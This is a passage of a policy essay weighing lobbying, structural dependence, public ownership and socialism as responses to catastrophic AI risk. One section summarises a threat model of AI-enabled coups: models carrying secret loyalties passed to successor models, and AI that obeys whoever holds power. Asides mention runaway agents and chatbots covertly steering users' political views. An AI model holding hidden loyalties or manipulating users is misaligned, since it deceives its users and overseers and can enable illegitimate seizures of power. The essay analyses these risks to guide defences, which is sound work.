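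None of these announcements included inspections or a limit on chips or training runs. The incident channel is still worth having, because it could stop one side from mistaking the other's runaway AI agents for an attack. But the Soviet Union expanded its germ weapons programme after signing a treaty without inspections, and a promise to keep AI under human control would be even harder to check.

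## Whether AI companies can block or weaken regulation

Safety rules, liability and limits on computing power all need a government to pass them and enforce them against some of the richest companies in the world. Many anticapitalists doubt that any government will do this while those companies stay in private hands. They expect the owners to block or weaken every rule that would cost them much. If they are right, even well-designed rules would do little to prevent a catastrophe.

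Venkatesh argues that owners can influence governments in three ways. They can pay for lobbyists and election campaigns. They can shape what voters want, because they own much of the media and have influence over universities. They can also damage the economy of a country whose government threatens them, because they decide where to invest. Venkatesh admits that governments have overruled owners before, for instance by restricting child labour, but says they mostly did so under pressure from unions, social movements and voters. People who haven't been born yet can't vote, strike or lobby, so they tend to lose in a conflict with owners.

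The point about unborn people is weaker for AI than for climate change. An AI catastrophe in the next ten years would kill people who can vote now, and by protecting themselves they would protect future generations too. Venkatesh accepts that unborn people couldn't vote in a socialist democracy either. So the argument depends mainly on how much power owners have over living voters and the politicians they elect.

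### The market as a prison

The political scientist Charles Lindblom argued in a 1982 article, "The Market as Prison", that businesses' control over investment can deter reform even if nobody bribes or lobbies a politician. *Lindblom on The Market As Prison* (Farrelly, 2007) summarises the argument. A government can forbid a company to do something, but in a market economy it can't order anyone to build a factory or hire more workers. Businesses do these things only if they expect a profit. When a reform lowers the profit they expect, they invest less, people lose their jobs, and voters blame the government. Companies don't have to coordinate for this to happen, since each one looks only at its own accounts. Politicians expect this reaction, so they drop many reforms before anyone asks them to.

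This claim is known as structural dependence. In *Politics is no Match for Business*, Blokland quotes Lindblom's 1977 remark that an official who favours business "does not have to be bribed, duped, or pressured". Blokland's example is Tesla's car factory in Brandenburg, a German state of 2.5 million people. The factory was expected to bring 12,000 jobs at first, and ministers were delighted. But even a government that badly wanted the investment couldn't simply ignore the law. Tesla had planned to start production in July 2021, and environmental checks and objections from local groups helped delay the opening until March 2022.

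Lindblom didn't think central planning was the answer. He believed that planners could never know enough to run a whole economy.

In *Structural Dependence of the State on Capital* (1988), Przeworski and Wallerstein used a mathematical model to test whether governments really are so dependent on capital. They found that a government can choose almost any division of consumption between workers and owners without stopping private investment, if it taxes the profits that owners spend on themselves but not the profits they reinvest.

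Suppose an owner has $100 of profit and can earn 10 percent a year by investing it. The government takes a share t of whatever the owner spends. Spending the money now buys 100 × (1 − t) dollars' worth of goods, and investing it for a year first buys 110 × (1 − t) dollars' worth. Waiting buys 10 percent more whatever t is, so the tax gives the owner no reason to invest less.

It is different if the owner expects the tax to go up. With no tax this year and a 50 percent tax next year, the owner can enjoy $100 now or $55 later, and will spend the money now. In general, each dollar of spending that the owner gives up this year buys

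(1 + r) × (1 − t₁) / (1 − t₀)

dollars of spending next year, where r is the return on the investment, t₀ is this year's tax rate and t₁ is next year's. If the two rates are equal, they cancel out. If the return is 10 percent and there is no tax yet, an expected tax of more than about 9 percent turns the investment into a loss. Przeworski and Wallerstein found the same pattern in their model. Policies that do no harm once they are in force can reduce investment while owners wait for them.

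Structural dependence is therefore a bigger problem for strong anticapitalism than for regulation. Owners who expect to lose everything have no reason to invest, so a government that promised to abolish private ownership would face the worst investment strike just before it acted.

AI safety rules also differ from a tax on owners' spending because some are meant to reduce investment, so a law that makes companies spend less on training more capable models is working as intended. Companies that expect such a law may rush to invest instead of withholding investment. A company that knows it will need a licence in 18 months has a good reason to train its biggest model before then. A rule that took effect immediately would prevent companies from either rushing or withholding investment in advance.

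### What $3 trillion can buy

By late October 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion to future spending, by Bloomberg's count. The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* notes that this includes leases of up to 30 years and some items unrelated to AI. A government that upset these five companies would seem to put a lot of money at risk.

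The present effect on the US economy is much smaller than $3 trillion suggests. The economist Jason Furman estimated in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026) that building data centres has so far raised US GDP by only about 0.3 percent, because most of the money goes on imports. The accompanying stock market boom brings the total to about 0.6 percent. Losing all of that would hurt, but the US economy grows by more than that in a normal year.

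Companies also lose some leverage once they commit money to data centres. They can threaten not to build one they haven't ordered yet, but they owe the rent on a 30-year lease whatever Congress does. Their strongest remaining leverage is the risk that they will go bankrupt. If a rule cut their income so much that they couldn't pay their debts, lenders and pension funds would lose money too, and the government might relax the rule to prevent a financial crisis. It rescued the big banks in 2008 for much the same reason. Each new lease adds to this leverage, which is a good argument for passing strict rules early.

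How much a rule threatens the investment also depends on its design. A ban on running existing models would leave the data centres idle, whereas under a cap on capability research, companies could still use them to serve paying customers. In Dean and Larsen's example, such a slowdown might even raise short-run earnings.

### Whose wishes become law

The best-known evidence that rich people control US policy comes from a 2014 study by the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page. They took 1,779 survey questions about proposed policy changes from 1981 to 2002 and checked whether each change happened within four years. Then they estimated how closely policy followed the wishes of three groups, holding the other two constant. Their estimates, reprinted in *Testing Inferences about American Politics* (Bashir, 2015), were 0.76 for people at the 90th percentile of income, 0.56 for organised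 interest groups and only 0.03 for people on average incomes, who seemed to have practically no influence of their own.

The data can't support such a strong conclusion. People on average and high incomes had such similar preferences (a correlation of 0.94) that it is hard to tell whose wishes politicians were following. When Bashir simulated a country in which average earners had substantial influence (a true figure of about 0.4), Gilens and Page's method still estimated it at practically zero in more than 20 percent of trials. In the 185 real cases where the two income groups were on opposite sides, average earners got their way 47 percent of the time.

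Gilens's earlier studies tried to avoid this problem by looking only at policies that one income group liked much more than another. Enns (2026), in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, argues that this made things worse. An example with invented numbers shows how:

| Bills | Support among poor people | Share that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Rich people like them more | 20% | 30% |
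| Rich people like them more | 40% | 40% |
| Poor people like them more | 60% | 25% |
| Poor people like them more | 80% | 35% |

Extra support from poor people goes with a better chance of passing, both among the bills that rich people like more and among the bills that poor people like more. But the best straight line through all four rows is flat, so a researcher who combined the two groups would conclude that poor people's opinions make no difference. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox.

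In the example, bills that rich people like more still do better than poor people's support alone would predict. Enns finds something similar in the real data but doubts that it is a real advantage for the affluent. Gelman (2026), in *Is government policy actually “virtually unrelated”?*, questions whether the political conclusion has changed much, and finds it hard to imagine that influence doesn't rise steeply towards the very top. Enns agrees about the very top. A family at the 90th percentile earned just over $155,000 in 2022, about what two schoolteachers in Bakersfield, California, might earn together. The surveys tell us almost nothing about billionaires, who are the people Venkatesh worries about.

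In the same data, even changes with broad support often weren't adopted, and this less famous result matters more for AI. When at least 80 percent of average earners wanted a change, they got it only 47 percent of the time, compared with 52 percent for changes that at least 80 percent of affluent people wanted. The US system makes any change difficult, which helps those who want policy to stay the same, as most of the AI industry has for most of the past few years.

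### The fights over AI laws

Meta spent about $26 million on federal lobbying in 2025, while OpenAI and Anthropic spent about $3 million each. Much more money has gone into elections. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs (groups that may spend unlimited amounts on elections but can't give money to candidates), raised about $125 million in 2025. Its largest donors include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) says such groups aim to block state AI rules and punish the lawmakers who push for them. A rival network, Public First, supports regulation and received $20 million from Anthropic.

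The two networks spent $50.7 million in the 2026 primaries, according to Sledge's count for The Intercept in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026), which is summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). They spent $21.3 million of this supporting or opposing one congressional candidate, Alex Bores, who had written New York's RAISE Act. Because there was money on both sides, Bores's loss in June doesn't show what effect either side's spending had. But state legislators thinking of writing an AI law now know that it could lead to millions of dollars of hostile advertising.

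After the primaries, Leading the Future became more cautious. By 26 October it had spent only $7.4 million on general-election races, though it reported $34 million in hand. Sledge links the change of tactics to a backlash in both parties. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that most of the Republicans whom AI super PACs had backed lost in November, and that the groups' biggest general-election bet, in South Carolina, also failed. The money was not enough to win these races, though the candidates may well have lost for reasons unrelated to AI.

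The industry's record on legislation is also mixed:

| Fight | What much of the industry wanted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 in California, 2024 | No law | The governor vetoed it |
| Ten-year freeze on state AI laws in Congress, July 2025 | The freeze | The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it |
| SB 53 in California, September 2025 | No law, or a light one | It passed, without SB 1047's liability for catastrophes |
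| Executive order against state AI laws, December 2025 | The order | President Trump signed it, but SB 53 took effect weeks later |
| RAISE Act in New York, December 2025 | No law, or a copy of SB 53 | It passed, without its ban on unsafe releases and with the top fine cut from $30 million to $3 million |
| EU rules on high-risk uses of AI, November 2025 | A delay | The European Commission proposed one |

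The veto of SB 1047 is the best evidence for structural dependence. Large majorities in California's legislature had passed the bill, although OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Governor Gavin Newsom began his veto message by pointing out that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. His stated objection was that the bill covered only the largest models and could miss dangerous small ones. But a year later he signed SB 53, whose main duties also apply only to the largest models, so this can hardly have been his whole reason. The companies couldn't have escaped SB 1047 by moving to Texas, because it would have covered any developer that did business in California. But California could still have lost jobs and tax revenue if they had moved, and that may be enough to worry a governor.

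The delay in Europe is weaker evidence of companies' influence over regulation than it looks. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in the EU's AI rules. The European Commission then proposed to postpone the rules on AI in areas such as hiring and credit from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. It did not propose to postpone the safety duties on the most capable models, which are the rules that bear on a catastrophe.

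Companies seem to do worst when the public is watching. In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), the political scientist Pepper Culpepper argued that business gets its way mostly on issues that few voters follow. The fights over AI laws fit this well. The proposed ten-year freeze on state AI laws was easy to understand, and it lost by 98 votes. But the governor and legislators removed the RAISE Act's ban on unsafe releases in talks after the legislature had voted, when hardly anyone outside Albany was paying attention.

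### When a government says no

On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, the US Commerce Department used export controls to make the company withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. At the government's request, OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6. An executive order that month had called for a voluntary system and stated that it imposed no licensing requirement, but Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) treats the resulting system as licensing in practice.

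This is hard to reconcile with the claim that owners can stop any rule that matters. The government took the best products of one of the world's most valuable start-ups off the market for 19 days without needing a new law. A politician who feared investors as much as Lindblom's theory suggests would surely have hesitated, though Lindblom never said that business always wins.

The order also shows why power without clear rules is dangerous. The administration had already quarrelled with Anthropic over the military use of its models, so outsiders can't tell how much of the decision was about safety. The Information reported that in early November the administration was still refusing to release information about its testing framework. Under a secret system, a company with allies in the White House could get gentler treatment than its competitors without anyone else knowing.

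Owners haven't won over the public either. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, found that 64 percent of US adults held that view, including majorities of both parties. Only 8 percent thought AI was developing too slowly. Lindblom suspected that business shapes opinion so thoroughly that voters rarely ask for anything it would dislike, but on AI most voters want something it would dislike. This could change, since Elon Musk controls both an AI developer and the social network X, and a company could train its chatbot to favor light regulation without many users noticing. It is unclear how many people would change their vote over AI. But so far, influence over opinion looks like the weakest of the owners' three sources of power.

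### Companies that ask for rules

Some owners and managers now say they want limits. In September, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Musk backed Amodei's call for a slowdown. More than 1,100 employees of AI companies had asked the US government in July to support international work on ways to pace automated AI development. When Amodei proposed a law in November, Sacks called it "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026).

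Regulatory capture means that a regulator or a law comes to serve the industry it is meant to restrain. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often ask for regulation because it keeps out new competitors. A start-up can't afford as many compliance lawyers as a large company can.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) believes that Amodei is sincere, but says the September proposals all benefit Anthropic and amount to letting the industry regulate itself. Karpf's main example is the proposal to have outside evaluators work inside AI companies. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. An evaluator who does similar work for a fifth of the pay will sooner or later apply for one of those jobs, and may not want to annoy a future employer. If the evaluators instead earn as much as the staff, Karpf expects the money to come from Anthropic's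 own backers. Karpf draws a comparison with Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before Enron collapsed.

Karpf is right about the evaluators' pay, but this is a reason for the government to employ them and to ban them from joining a developer for a few years after they leave. The charge of self-regulation is weaker than it was in September, because Amodei's November plan would let government agencies block training runs and releases. Karpf's worry still applies to the details, since the same companies will have the most influence over how the agencies measure danger.

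Sacks's argument is weaker. SB 53 already spares smaller developers its heaviest duties, and a federal law could do the same. Sacks is also a technology investor, so his own interests are involved. If strict rules did keep some companies out of the race, this could reduce the risk of a catastrophe, because the risk falls with fewer competitors in both Armstrong and colleagues' model and Gan's. Competition would weaken and the remaining companies would gain power, which is a serious harm but not the one that safety rules are meant to prevent.

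How much a proposed rule would restrict the company proposing it is more informative than the company's motives. DuPont supported the ban on CFCs partly out of self-interest, and the ban still worked. Anthropic's support for compulsory outside evaluators doesn't show that it would accept rules that restrict it, because it already lets METR in. Its support for the waiting period is better evidence, because the wait would most delay the fastest-improving developers, including Anthropic.

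### What companies accept and what they resist

AI companies mostly accept laws that make them publish safety policies and report incidents. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, which changed little for the company because it was already doing much of what the law requires. Many companies would also like one national law instead of many state laws, especially if the national law is weaker.

AI companies have resisted liability for catastrophes and bans on unsafe releases much harder than reporting requirements. SB 1047, which included liability, never became law, and the RAISE Act survived only after it lost its ban on unsafe releases. One would expect this from companies that care about profit, because a report costs them a few salaries, while a court award or a blocked model could cost them billions.

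Amodei's November plan fits the race models, although it seems to break the pattern by including the power to block AI models. In the race models, a company loses by slowing down alone and gains if everyone slows down together. Companies would therefore resist a strict rule most when it doesn't cover a competitor, and some may welcome the same rule when it covers everyone. Strict federal rules therefore have a better chance of passing than strict state rules, and any rule is harder to pass if Chinese developers can ignore it.

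Owners can delay rules and remove the strongest parts, but they can't stop every rule that matters, contrary to the anticapitalist argument. California passed an AI safety law only a year after the veto, but that law creates no liability for catastrophes and no power to stop a model. If the danger is a few years away, a delay like that could be as bad as a defeat. The next test will be the bills in Congress that would let the government block a model. The companies can't easily oppose such a bill outright now that their leaders have publicly asked for limits, so their lobbyists will probably try to change its definitions, exemptions and start dates.

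## Public ownership of AI companies

If private owners can delay AI rules and remove their strongest parts, a government could instead own shares in AI companies and appoint directors who vote for caution. Proposals range from each company giving the government 5 percent of its stock to the state taking over the whole industry.

### Half of every large AI company

US Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026) on 18 June. In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, he argues mainly that companies trained AI on everyone's work, so everyone should share the wealth. He also mentions a fear that AI smarter than humans could act independently, "with potentially catastrophic consequences", and claims that public ownership would give people a say in what gets built.

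The bill covers any company that takes in more than $200 million a year from AI data centres, AI chips and computers, advanced robots, or AI models trained with at least 10²⁵ operations. Reason's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* (2026) says Tesla, Waymo, Nvidia and Dell would have to hand over stock (the payment in the headline would actually be yearly). The bill would not cover a laboratory that has raised billions but sells nothing. Safe Superintelligence, a start-up co-founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist, was valued at $32 billion in 2025 without a product. The bill handles the compute threshold well, since the Treasury would adjust it every year as training became more efficient.

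The bill would give a company with other businesses 90 days to separate them from its AI business. Google would have to split its AI work from its search engine, whose profits help fund that work. Read literally, the bill would also stop Amazon and Google from owning shares in Anthropic, because no firm in another line of business could hold part of an AI company. This could slow AI development considerably by cutting off some of its richest backers. But a laboratory that lost those backers would need money from customers sooner, giving it a reason to rush releases.

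Each company would then pay a tax in newly created stock. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition* explains that a company with 100 shares would have to create another 100 and give them to the government. The existing owners would keep their 100 shares but own half of the company instead of all of it. The company would keep its chips, staff and cash, and its research could continue at the same speed.

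The tax on later shares would do more to slow AI companies down. Whenever a company issued a share to an investor or employee, it would have to give the government one too. Suppose a company is worth $100 billion, split equally between the government and private owners, and raises $10 billion by selling shares to new investors at a fair price. The company is now worth $110 billion. The government owns $55 billion of that and the new investors own $10 billion, which leaves the old private owners with $45 billion, $5 billion less than before. They gain only if each dollar raised adds more than two dollars to the company's value.

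This would probably slow AI companies more than any other part of the bill, though it seems to be a side effect. Companies could avoid the slowdown by borrowing, because the government would then bear half the interest as well as take half the gains.

### Seven commissioners and a tied vote

An Independent Commission for Democratic AI would control the government's shares. The president would appoint its seven members from lists drawn up by the Speaker of the House and the Senate majority leader, and no more than four could belong to the same party. The members would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. The bill doesn't rank these goals, so the commission could accept a risky model because the company needed the money.

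In his summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, Sanders promises a commissioner with expertise in AI safety. The bill requires only experience in developing, deploying or governing AI, so a product manager from OpenAI could qualify after two years away from the industry.

The commission would have half the votes in each company and could normally elect half of the directors. Sanders writes that the government could use this power to "block decisions that hurt our citizens". The public directors could do this when managers need the board's approval, for instance to build a data centre, because a tied vote would withhold it. But if managers were already training a dangerous model, the public directors would need a majority to stop them, so one private director would have to vote with them. The bill would make that a little easier, because shareholders couldn't sue over a board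 decision that put public safety ahead of profit.

The bill's worst flaw as a safety measure is that it forbids the commission to use its votes in rival companies in any way that coordinates how they compete. An owner of half of every AI company has little financial reason to care which one wins, so it could otherwise ask them all to slow down together, much as Gan's common rule would. The American Action Forum expects coordination anyway, since all the public directors would have the same goals, and worries that this would slow innovation. For anyone worried about a catastrophe, that slowdown would be the plan's main attraction. Congress could improve the bill a lot by exempting joint decisions to slow down dangerous work.

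Finally, the fund could pay an annual dividend of 5 percent of its value, through direct payments and spending on services such as health care and housing. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, estimates the fund's value at $7 trillion. Five percent of that is $350 billion, or about $1,030 for each of 340 million Americans.

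The source of the money is less clear. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) reports that the fund could not sell its stock. Sanders said the payments would come from the companies' dividends, but acknowledged that many AI companies aren't profitable. Private shareholders would receive the same dividends on their half, so the companies would have to pay out $700 billion a year in total. Dividends on this scale would slow the AI race, because the companies couldn't spend that money on chips. The dividends would also give the government a reason to want AI companies to earn as much as possible.

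### A government that lives on AI

Some people on the left who want to nationalise AI companies reject Sanders's plan because, if AI pays for social programmes, politicians who want to protect those programmes will hesitate to slow AI down. Suppose the fund has been paying out for a few years when a regulator halts the training of new models for a year, and AI stocks lose half their value. A family of four that had been getting about $4,100 a year would get half as much and would blame the regulator.

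Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker cut the payment by about half during a budget crisis. Two years later Mike Dunleavy won the governorship after promising to restore full payments. Voters can become attached to these payments. But Alaska's fund, like Norway's, invests across many industries, so closing an oil field does little damage to its value. Sanders's fund would hold only AI and robotics companies. Congress could let it exchange those shares for investments across many industries, which would weaken the objection, but the public would lose its shareholder votes in AI companies.

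A defender of the plan could correctly reply that $1,000 is very little compared with the danger. If a life is worth $10 million, $1,000 a year is fair compensation for an extra 1 in 10,000 chance of dying each year, so anyone who thinks AI is more dangerous than that should gladly give up the dividend for a pause that removed the danger. But people notice a missing payment much more easily than a slightly lower chance of extinction. The government also already depends on AI through taxes and the stock market, so the dividend would strengthen an existing temptation to avoid a pause.

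Leddy reports in *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity* that Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, sees a similar conflict of interest in law enforcement. The federal government buys from, taxes and investigates AI companies, and can prosecute them. DeHaven doubts that it could stay neutral if it also owned part of them. Konisky and Teodoro found that regulators fine public plants less often than private ones, which suggests that his doubt is reasonable.

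### Taking over the laboratories

In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, the journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026) calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not control, and wants the government to take over the companies completely. Ackerman attacks a draft law, supported by Anthropic, under which regulators would block a model that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. Ackerman treats this as permission to kill up to 50 people, which is unfair because a threshold for blocking a model doesn't make smaller harms legal.

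Ackerman also suspects that AI companies may be exaggerating the danger to inflate a bubble. If so, the government would overpay by buying them now. The US Constitution requires the government to pay a fair price for property it takes, and Sanders's estimate implies a price of around $14 trillion for all the companies the bill covers, more than twice the federal government's annual revenue. The few frontier developers alone would cost much less.

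Full ownership would end the problem of the tied vote, since the government could order a halt. But a government determined enough to buy the companies to slow them down could pass a law that did the same at far lower cost. The best argument for buying them anyway is that an owner can see everything inside a company and replace its managers, while a regulator has to catch people who may be hiding information.

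A cheaper option is to station officials in private laboratories and give them the power to stop dangerous work. The Pentagon already keeps inspectors at weapons makers' factories, and the evaluators in the SAFE AI Act would have a similar role. The Pentagon's inspectors have an easier job, because they can check a missile against a specification the Pentagon has approved, and nobody has written one for a safe AI system. The Pentagon is also often the main customer, so it can delay a weapon without another buyer complaining.

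Others would allow only one laboratory to develop frontier AI, publicly owned and legally chartered to serve the public instead of making a profit. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, merging the American developers would reduce the number of teams, but it would not remove the foreign teams or change the importance of skill, and it could increase enmity between the remaining teams. In the simplest version, five teams with an enmity of 0.5 face a 60 percent chance of disaster. Merging four of them eliminates the risk if enmity stays the same, but leaves it at 50 percent if the foreign team sees the merged laboratory as a military project and enmity rises to 1.

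A single laboratory could make it easier to negotiate with China, because the US government could promise a slowdown and carry it out itself. But it would put all of the country's safety research under one management. If that management chose a bad method, no other American laboratory would be working at the frontier on a better one.

Governments can also build public models and leave private companies alone. In September 2025, two Swiss federal universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, a language model that anyone can download, along with the code and the means to reconstruct its training data. The larger version has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. By the usual formula, training took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

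Apertus does nothing to slow the companies that are ahead of it. If a public model caught up with them, it would add another team to the race, and anyone who downloaded it could remove its safeguards. The main safety benefit of Apertus is that building it trains people who understand large models and don't work for the companies. A regulator could hire them, which would help it avoid depending on company employees the way the FAA depends on Boeing's.

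### Whoever controls the state controls the AI

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar point out that seizing power illegally has always required help from many people. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and civil servants can refuse illegal orders. AI systems that replaced them might obey whoever was in charge. A head of state could demand military AI that was loyal to them personally. Someone at an AI lab could give a model a secret loyalty, which it might pass on to the models it helped to build. A small group could also keep the best models for itself and use them to plan, hack and design weapons better than anyone who might resist.

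Davidson and colleagues recommend AI systems that refuse to help with a coup, audits for hidden loyalties, and access to the strongest models for several independent institutions. A single state laboratory would make it harder to spread access in this way. Their argument also applies to company executives, who are unelected, but a president who took over the laboratories would already command an army.

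Sanders's bill is meant to limit the president's influence by allowing commissioners to be removed only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Eleven days after Sanders introduced it, the Supreme Court struck down the same kind of protection for members of the Federal Trade Commission. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that Congress probably can no longer protect members of similar commissions who wield executive power. It is unclear whether voting a company's shares counts as executive power, and the Court upheld the protection for the Federal Reserve's governors the same day. If the commissioners lost their protection, a president could fire those who disobeyed and so control half the votes in every large AI company.

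The Congressional Research Service notes that Congress could still require more than a simple majority for important decisions. If five of the seven commissioners had to agree before the public directors could support a risky project, a president's allies would need at least one vote from outside their party, since no party could have more than four seats. Leaving seats empty would only make it harder for the president to get five votes.

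Supporters of nationalisation reply that presidents already control AI, and the forced withdrawal of Anthropic's two models in June suggests they are partly right. But the power to take a model off the market doesn't necessarily let a president decide whom the next model will obey, as ownership would.

A public laboratory might also race for military reasons. The United States started the Manhattan Project largely out of fear that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. By late 1944 there was good evidence that Germany was not close to having one, and the physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project. Hardly anyone else left, and the project tested a bomb in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered. Governments have kept nuclear weapons out of private hands, as Ackerman wants them to do with AI, but by 1986 they had about 70,000 of these weapons.

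### Innovation and free speech

In *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026), Adam Thierer opposes both full nationalisation of AI companies and small government stakes in them. Thierer thinks markets find out what works by letting many companies try different things, whereas under public ownership officials would choose which firms and technical methods to support. This argument is persuasive for most software. For the most dangerous systems, slower innovation is the purpose of the policy, and trial and error is a bad way to learn about mistakes that could kill everyone. Still, Sanders's bill would slow innovation far more widely than safety requires, since it also covers companies that make warehouse robots.

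Thierer's warning about freedom is harder to answer. People ask chatbots about politics, and the bill would let a government commission elect half the directors of the companies that decide how the chatbots reply. A rule against political interference would help, but the government would have to enforce it against itself. Thierer, a strong opponent of public ownership, prefers broad taxes or regulations that apply to everyone, which leaves room for some safety laws.

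### What voters and the White House want

Public ownership of AI companies is popular. Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) asked 849 American adults whether they supported a senator's proposal to make AI companies "transfer 50% of their stock to a fund owned by the American public". Sixty-nine percent did, 21 percent strongly and 48 percent somewhat. When the question named Sanders, 64 percent of another 841 people supported the proposal. Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on* (2026) puts support among Republicans at 59 percent without the name and 48 percent with it.

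These figures probably exaggerate how many people have made up their minds. The question didn't mention the commission, the board seats or any cost, and the published answers include no "unsure" option. About a third of people chose "unsure" on two other questions in the survey that offered it. The half-share was also less popular than regulation. In the same survey, 81 percent wanted the federal government to have the power to block the release of a risky AI system, again with no "unsure" option.

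The Trump administration has also acquired shares in companies. It has made 30 investment deals worth $27 billion since January 2025, including one with Intel, according to Schena (2026) in *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers*. In *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, Wilkins and Tucker (2026) defend public shareholding as a way to give people a say in how a few companies change work and public life, but criticize the administration for making its deals with little or no public debate.

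Moon (2026) reports in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake* that Altman has suggested the leading AI companies each give the government 5 percent of their stock. Fortune's *Should Americans get an equity stake in AI* (2026) reports that the administration would probably need approval from Congress to hold such shares directly. On 1 October, Stan (2026) reported in *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic* that President Trump had ruled out nationalising the companies but said the government "might" take stakes in them. Anthropic and the administration have denied discussing a stake.

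A 5 percent stake would be much easier to obtain than the 50 percent in Sanders's proposal, which Roll Call thought unlikely to become law under a Republican Congress. It would also do much less for safety, because an owner of 5 percent can't block anything alone but still profits when the share price rises. In the October interview, Trump boasted that the government had made about $60 billion on Intel, and repeated that regulation could put AI companies out of business. A small stake could therefore be worse than none, because it would give the government another reason to keep AI companies growing and almost no power to slow them down.

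## Replacing capitalism: designs, routes, time and dangers

A government that owned shares in AI companies would still depend on a capitalist economy. Strong anticapitalists want to replace that economy altogether. Whether this would make AI safer depends on what system they choose and whether they could finish replacing capitalism before the most dangerous AI systems arrive.

### Who would decide to train a dangerous model

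Under central planning, a ministry would decide whether to train a new model and could stop one with a single order. No investor could punish it for caution. But its officials would answer to leaders who feared foreign rivals, as the officials behind the Soviet germ programme did. Central planning might also need advanced AI to work. The economist Ludwig von Mises argued in 1920 that planners can't tell what to produce without market prices, and some socialists now reply that computers could solve the problem. If they are right, planners would come to rely on AI systems for the food supply and could hardly switch them off. People could then lose control slowly, much as Kulveit and colleagues fear, with the state rather than the market driving the change.

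Market socialism keeps competition between firms but gives the firms to their workers. In *Envisioning Real Utopias*, the sociologist Erik Olin Wright (2010) discusses Mondragon, a group of cooperatives in Spain's Basque Country that has around 70,000 workers. In an AI cooperative, the members or their elected managers would decide which models to train.

Worker-owners could easily decide to race. Suppose the $500 billion company in the earlier example belonged to 5,000 workers instead of a thousand investors, and could still earn $5 billion by releasing a model with a one in a thousand chance of killing everyone. Each member would gain $1 million from the release. Each would also take a one in a thousand chance of losing a $100 million share in the company and a life valued at $10 million, an expected loss of $110,000. Selfish members would therefore vote for the release. The cooperative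 would need about 450,000 members before each member's expected loss exceeded the gain.

Real workers care about more than money, but so do some investors, and in a market both can lose money by acting on their other concerns. In 2013 one of Mondragon's best-known firms, the appliance maker Fagor, went bankrupt after the other cooperatives refused to keep lending to it. A cautious AI cooperative could also go bankrupt if it lost its customers.

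There is a little evidence about how AI workers would vote. When OpenAI's board fired Altman in 2023, nearly all the staff took his side. Many of them were about to be able to sell shares at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion, which may have influenced them, though they may simply have trusted him. The 1,100 employees who signed the July 2026 letter on pacing AI wanted more caution, but they asked the government to act, perhaps because they thought their own employers couldn't slow down alone.

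Worker ownership would still help somewhat. A cooperative can't sell control to investors, so it would struggle to raise the billions of dollars that frontier AI requires. In the philosopher David Schweickart's version of market socialism, public banks would provide the money, and they could refuse to fund a dangerous training run. Workers are also reluctant to automate their own jobs. The economists Ben Craig and John Pencavel found in 1992 that when business was bad, plywood cooperatives in the American north-west tended to cut pay, while ordinary mills cut employment. This preference for keeping jobs would slow workers' loss of bargaining power to automation, at least until a competitor with hardly any human members undercut the other firms.

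Democratic planners want the people affected by a decision to make it together. In 1988 the British economist Pat Devine proposed that firms should still sell to customers, but that large investments should be decided by a board for each industry, with seats for workers, customers, suppliers, local communities and the firms themselves. Such a board could set one pace for every AI laboratory in the country, like the common rule in Gan's model, so a laboratory would lose nothing by being careful. Of these designs, Devine's would do the most to limit racing between domestic laboratories. But Congress could set up a similar board for AI alone, without changing ownership in the rest of the economy.

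Democratic planning has also had few trials. One of Wright's examples is Porto Alegre, a Brazilian city where residents began helping to set the city budget in 1989. They mostly chose between projects such as paving and sewers, which they could judge from experience. Citizens deciding whether a model was safe to train would need help from experts, most of whom would work at the AI labs.

### Public goods and conscience

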